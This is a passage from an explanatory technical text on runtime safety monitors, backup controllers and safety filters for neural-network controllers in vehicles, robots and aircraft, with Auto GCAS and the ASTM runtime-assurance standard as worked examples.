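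*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training behind a filter can still produce the best safe controller if the filter is good enough, although researchers have often assumed that filtering limits how good the network can become. If the filter assumes that the vehicle has only half its real braking power, the vehicle will never be able to stay at full speed until it is 40 metres from the wall, however long the network trains. *FAITH* (2026) proves a similar result for a perfect filter, but notes that the result does not carry over to its own learned filter, which is only approximately correct.

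Training behind a filter can also leave the network dependent on it. Suppose the network is rewarded for speed and the filter limits acceleration to zero. Proposing full throttle then produces the same motion and reward as proposing zero acceleration, so training does not discourage it. Phan and colleagues saw a similar problem in their pendulum experiment and solved it by penalising bad commands.

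Many learning algorithms train a second network, the critic, to estimate how good each command is. When a filter replaces an unsafe command, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises training the critic on the command that the plant carried out. Otherwise the critic would learn to rate the unsafe command by the results of the safe one that replaced it.

*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment so that the network learns to avoid needless corrections. An engineer who later removes the filter or makes it less strict can no longer rely on the training results, because the network may have been proposing dangerous commands all along without any effect on its score.

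## What the runtime guarantee assumes, and how it is used in practice

The proof behind a monitor and backup requires nothing of the network, but it does depend on the plant, the sensors, the computer and the engineers' choice of safe set. Written out as an argument, it has five premises:

1. The plant model bounds reality. The true next state is always among those the model allows for.
2. The monitor knows the state well enough to tell whether it lies in the safe set.
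3. The monitor acts in time, before the plant can leave the set.
4. The backup has the authority to act. Its commands reach the motors or brakes, which can carry them out.
5. The safe set captures what matters, so a plant that stays in it does no harm.

If all five premises hold and the plant starts in the safe set, it does no harm, whatever command the network proposes. If any premise fails, the plant may crash even though every step of the proof is correct. Safety filters rely on the same premises, except that the filter's corrected command replaces the backup's.

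### When the plant differs from the model

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* describes a rover that needs more room to stop than its model predicts. In the standard model of such a vehicle, its speed follows the command exactly, but the real rover's wheels slip on a corridor floor. The researchers therefore set its speed limits by experiment.

The usual remedy is to add a bounded disturbance to the model and prove safety for every disturbance within the bounds. This often adds little computation to a filter. If the disturbance enters the barrier condition linearly and its permitted values form a polytope, the filter only needs to check the polytope's corners.

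The monitor has to plan for the worst case, which makes it cautious. If the vehicle approaching the wall can brake at anywhere from 3 to 5 metres per second squared, depending on the road, the monitor has to assume 3. At 20 metres per second it must then allow 67 metres for stopping, although 40 would be enough on a dry road. A more detailed model could narrow the range, but *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* points out that complex models are laborious to build and sometimes predict worse than the simple ones they replace.

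### When the monitor has the wrong state

In December 2023 an F-16 crashed off South Korea after its navigation system and its backup both failed in bad weather (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *F-16 Navigation System Failure in Bad Weather Led to Crash off Korea*, 2024). The pilot lost the primary flight and navigation instruments and ejected safely. A monitor that depended on those instruments would have had no reliable information about the aircraft's state to check.

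Small sensor errors are easier to handle. The monitor checks every state consistent with the measurements and intervenes if any is too close to the edge of the safe set. If the distance reading may be wrong by 1 metre and the speed reading by 0.5 metres per second, a vehicle that measures its speed as 20 metres per second has to allow for 20.5. With b = 5, it then needs 42 metres to stop, plus 1 metre for the distance error, so the monitor acts at 43 metres instead of 40.

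A margin of this kind doesn't help when a sensor fails completely, so engineers compare sensors with one another and with the laws of motion. If the measured speed is 20 metres per second and the measured position hasn't changed for a second, at least one reading is wrong. The monitor can then ignore the faulty sensor or stop intervening. Stopping leaves the plant unprotected, but acting on a wrong estimate of the state can be worse. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, recovers the aircraft by rolling it upright and pulling up. If its orientation data were wrong, it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so it must not activate when a system it relies on has failed.

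### Why cameras make this harder

"The vehicle has not passed the wall" can be written as d ≥ 0, where d is the distance to the wall, which a sensor measures. "No pedestrian ahead" can also be written as an inequality, but only in terms of people's true positions, which a camera doesn't measure. A camera produces perhaps three million numbers for the brightness and colour of its pixels. Nobody can write down a formula that separates images with a pedestrian from those without one, so engineers train a network to do it.

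When a network identifies pedestrians in images, a verifier has no formal definition of a correct answer to check against. It can prove that slightly brightening an image would not change the network's answer, but not that the answer is right. A runtime monitor has the same problem if it gets its list of pedestrians from the network. If the network misses someone, that person is absent from the state the monitor receives, so the monitor can work correctly and still classify an unsafe situation as safe.

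One remedy is to base the safety check on a different sensor. The rover's monitor and backup use only LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light, while the untrusted part of the system uses the camera. LiDAR can measure the distance to an object without identifying it. But a monitor that uses only distances can't distinguish an empty cardboard box from a child, so it must stop for both, and it can't predict that a person on the pavement is about to step out.

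The other remedy is to bound the perception network's errors and prove safety for every error within that bound. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) does this for fixed controllers. Standard Hamilton-Jacobi methods assume that the controller receives the true state. Lin and colleagues instead let an imagined adversary choose the error in the estimated state at every moment, within the bound, and compute the starting states from which even the worst choice causes no failure.

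The first example is an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second. A network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it is pointing. A simple formula then sets the steering from these estimates. The aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the centreline, and the calculation covers 20 seconds of taxiing. With three state variables and about a million grid cells, the calculation took at most two seconds on a graphics processor.

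Lin and colleagues based the error bounds on the network's errors on simulated runway images. The aircraft's starting state was provably safe when the bounds covered 99.68 per cent of those errors, but when they covered 99.7 per cent, the worst errors within the bounds could steer the aircraft off the runway. Other settings of the steering formula remained safe with the wider bounds.

Even with 99.68 per cent coverage, a run can easily include an error outside the bounds. Suppose the camera takes ten images per second and the errors are independent. A 20-second run uses 200 images, and the chance that all of their errors fall within the bounds is 0.9968²⁰⁰, or about 53 per cent. One larger error may not cause an accident, but the proof no longer covers the run. Real errors also tend to cluster, because glare or rain affects many images in a row, and images from a simulator may not include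 the conditions that cause the worst errors.

The second example is a simulated rover that drives in the dark at 1 metre per second. The error in each of its position coordinates can grow by 0.1 metres per second until the rover switches on its headlights, which use a lot of energy. Lin and colleagues first find the set of states from which the rover would be safe with its lights always on. For each of these states, they compute the shortest time in which the growing errors could take the rover out of the set. At runtime, the rover must switch on its lights before that time runs out, so it uses energy on them only when safety requires it.

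Random testing is a poor substitute for this calculation. Lin and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations with random errors from each of the rover's grid states, and these still missed many of the unsafe states that the calculation found. In a separate comparison with one obstacle and a small ReLU controller, the region that the set-based tool NNV marked as unsafe was 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as the one from the Hamilton-Jacobi method. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, while the Hamilton-Jacobi method took about 27 seconds on a graphics processor. That advantage depends on having few state variables, because the Hamilton-Jacobi method needs a grid.

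### Keeping the monitor on time

A monitor that shares a computer with the neural network can miss its deadline even if the monitor itself has no faults. Neural-network software usually runs on a full operating system such as Linux, with large libraries and hardware designed to be fast on average. If the computer freezes for half a second, a vehicle moving at 20 metres per second travels 10 metres unsupervised. An attacker who breaks into the neural network's software might also be able to switch off the monitor.

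*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* describes a design that separates the neural network from the safety software on a single chip. A *hypervisor*, a small program that runs directly on the hardware, divides the processor cores, memory and ports between two domains. The network runs in one domain. The other, the safety domain, contains the monitor, the backup controller and the connection to the motors, so every command from the network has to pass through it.

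This was tested on a rod balanced on the end of a rotating arm. The rod falls quickly if the controller is late, so the safety domain issued a command every 4 milliseconds and ran the monitor every 2 milliseconds. When somebody pushed the rod, the network drove it towards instability, and the monitor switched to a linear backup that steadied it.

In 10,000 measurements, the slowest trip to the network and back took 3.976 milliseconds, just inside the limit. A slower trip could still happen, but the monitor also checks whether a fresh command has arrived and can switch to the backup if none has. A shortcut in the monitor weakens the guarantee more. To save time, the monitor tested only whether the current state was recoverable and did not predict where the next command would lead, although the switching proof needs that prediction. The researchers left it out because their recoverable region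 was much smaller than the true one and the omission never caused a failure in their tests.

The rover was a harder test. The safety domain limited its speed to 1.5 metres per second near an obstacle, limited it to 1 metre per second when it got closer, and stopped it when it got closer still. The network never commanded more than 1 metre per second, so in normal driving only the full stop could affect the rover. When somebody threw a cardboard box in front of it, the safety domain triggered a stop within one LiDAR scan, or a tenth of a second. In a simulated attack, the researchers doubled the network's speed commands, to as much as 2 metres per second. The rover swerved more than usual, but the safety domain slowed it near the walls and it reached the end of the corridor without a collision.

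Isolation took considerable work. The team had to divide the rover's ports between the domains, reserve two of the four processor cores for safety, and debug the system over several rounds. The experiments are good evidence that isolation is practical on small machines. They are weak evidence about which product or design is best, because they did not compare the hypervisor with a competing design and three of the researchers hold shares in the company that makes it.

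### When the backup cannot act

A command to brake is useful only if the car can brake that hard. Suppose a car's tyres can provide 5 metres per second squared of acceleration for braking and cornering combined. If the network steers the car through a bend that uses 4 of this, only √(5² − 4²) = 3 is left for braking. From 20 metres per second, the car would need 67 metres to stop on the bend, compared with 40 on a straight road.

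Holding some capacity in reserve solves this. If the monitor limits cornering to 3, the car always has 4 available for braking and can stop in 50 metres, but it has to take every bend about 13 per cent more slowly.

Auto GCAS has a similar limit. A wing's maximum lift grows with the square of the airspeed, so an aircraft can pull 5 g only above √5, or about 2.2, times its stalling speed in level flight. The system may not start a recovery when the aircraft is too slow or its nose is too high relative to the airflow. When the speed is too low, it has to warn the pilot that the protection is gone.

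Pilots can also interrupt a recovery or turn the system off. This protects them from a faulty monitor, but the guarantee then depends on their leaving the system on.

### When the safe set leaves something out

The proof covers only the requirements that the engineers wrote into the allowed set, and checking the proof will not reveal any they left out. For example, a car that stops on a level crossing satisfies the braking condition v² ≤ 2bd, but a train can still hit it.

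If Auto GCAS always kept the aircraft away from the ground, it would prevent landings. During aerial refuelling, a sudden pull-up could send the aircraft into the tanker. The designers therefore disabled automatic recoveries in both situations, so the system doesn't protect the aircraft then.

Avoiding the ground does not prevent collisions in the air. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) describes how the developers built a separate system for that, Auto ACAS, and then combined it with Auto GCAS. Handling a second hazard takes more than adding a second monitor, because the manoeuvre that avoids one hazard may lead into the other. Auto GCAS on the F-16 has a single manoeuvre, while Auto ACAS chooses among nine.

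### Auto GCAS in service

Auto GCAS is the best-documented example of this approach in regular use. It continually predicts the path a recovery would follow and compares it with a stored terrain map plus a safety buffer. If the path would touch the buffer, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, then returns control once the aircraft is clear.

In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g over Arizona. The F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, flying nearby, called three times for the student to recover. Auto GCAS took over at about the third call, and the aircraft levelled out less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

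The designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off. A 1995 study tested how late the system could act by having pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded that a recovery would not annoy an alert pilot if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. The 2016 dive averaged more than 900 feet per second, which is over 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds.

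Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014, and says more than 600 F-16s carry it. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, probably as of an earlier date. It also says the system can prevent 98 per cent of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground, which cause three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths. Confirming that figure would require a count of the crashes the system failed to prevent as well as the saves. The F-35 received the system in 2019, and technicians were still servicing it on F-16s in March 2026, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

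In all these cases the untrusted controller is a human pilot. The record supports the architecture, but it doesn't show how often the backup controller would have to take over from a neural network, or whether the network would fail in ways that a pilot doesn't.

| System | What proposes the commands | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auto GCAS | A pilot | In military service since 2014 |
| Robotarium | Programs that outside users submit | Working research facility |
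| Rod and rover under a hypervisor | Small neural networks | Laboratory experiments |
| Whole-arm filter on π0.5 | A large robot policy | Simulation and a few laboratory trials |

The Robotarium lets anyone run code on a group of small wheeled robots over the internet. Checking every program in advance would take too long, so a barrier-function filter changes the commands that would make robots collide. These unchecked programs resemble an unverified network more closely than a pilot does, though the robots are slow and confined to a 12-by-14-foot arena.

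### A standard for aircraft

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) turns the approach into requirements, mainly for drones. ASTM is a standards organisation, not a regulator. The standard applies to any *complex function*, meaning software or hardware that hasn't gone through accepted aviation assurance. It lists machine learning as an example.

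The designer places four trusted parts around this function. An input manager checks the sensor data, a safety monitor looks for dangerous behaviour, a recovery function provides the backup, and a switch selects which output the aircraft uses. Each part must meet the level of assurance set by a safety assessment. The system counts as covered only where the monitor can detect a problem and a recovery function can deal with it. If the monitor works at speeds up to 30 metres per second and the recovery function works up to 25, the system is covered only up to 25 metres per second.

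The standard also lets developers upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. This would matter a great deal for neural networks, which developers retrain often. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) had already proposed a design, based on the standard's 2017 edition, that used a learned component as the complex function.

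Following the standard doesn't give an operator permission to fly. When ASTM wrote the 2021 edition, no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial drones with such functions. Regulators and manufacturers did take part in the discussion, and Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who explained the reasons for the revision, included people from the US Federal Aviation Administration and Boeing.

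### Proving the network safe or supervising it

A proof about the network itself needs most of the same premises. It can fail because of a wrong plant model, a bad sensor, a late command, a weak brake or a requirement that leaves something out. What it avoids is the need for a backup and a monitor. The two approaches differ mainly in these respects:

| | Proof about the network | Monitor and backup |
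| --- | --- | --- |
| Task performance | Can be part of the proof | Outside the guarantee |
| Needless interventions | None | Likely if the safe set is small |
| Large networks | Usually out of reach | No limit from the network's size |
| Retraining | Needs a new check | Needs no new safety proof |
| Faults or attacks on the network's computer | Outside the proof | Covered if the safety functions are isolated |
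| Added parts that can fail | None | Monitor, backup and switch |

A monitor can keep a system safe without ensuring that it completes its task. CORA's proof for the quadrotor showed that it would reach the right altitude within 5 seconds, whereas a monitor could only have kept it from hitting something. A monitored drone whose network outputs useless commands may hover safely under its backup controller until the battery runs low. In the racing-car tests described earlier, the backup did most of the driving on the real track. A direct proof that the network's commands always pass the monitor's check would rule out these interventions, but for most networks no such proof exists.

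A poor network can also make the whole system less safe, because one of the guarantee's premises might fail at each intervention. Suppose a drone's network needs rescuing once every 1,000 flight hours and the rescue fails 2 per cent of the time, the rate implied by the Air Force laboratory's figure for Auto GCAS. The drone would then crash about once every 50,000 hours. In commercial aviation, a failure is considered "extremely improbable" at around one in a billion flight hours. To meet that figure with the same backup, the network must need rescuing no more than once in 20 million hours. If fog causes errors in both the network and the monitor, rescues will fail more often in the same conditions that make them necessary.

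*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* treats a monitor as a supplement to some confidence in the main controller, not a substitute for that confidence. It advises against using a monitor where a simple controller would meet the requirements or where engineers can verify the main controller exhaustively, because a monitor adds cost, components that can fail and ways for an attacker to get in.
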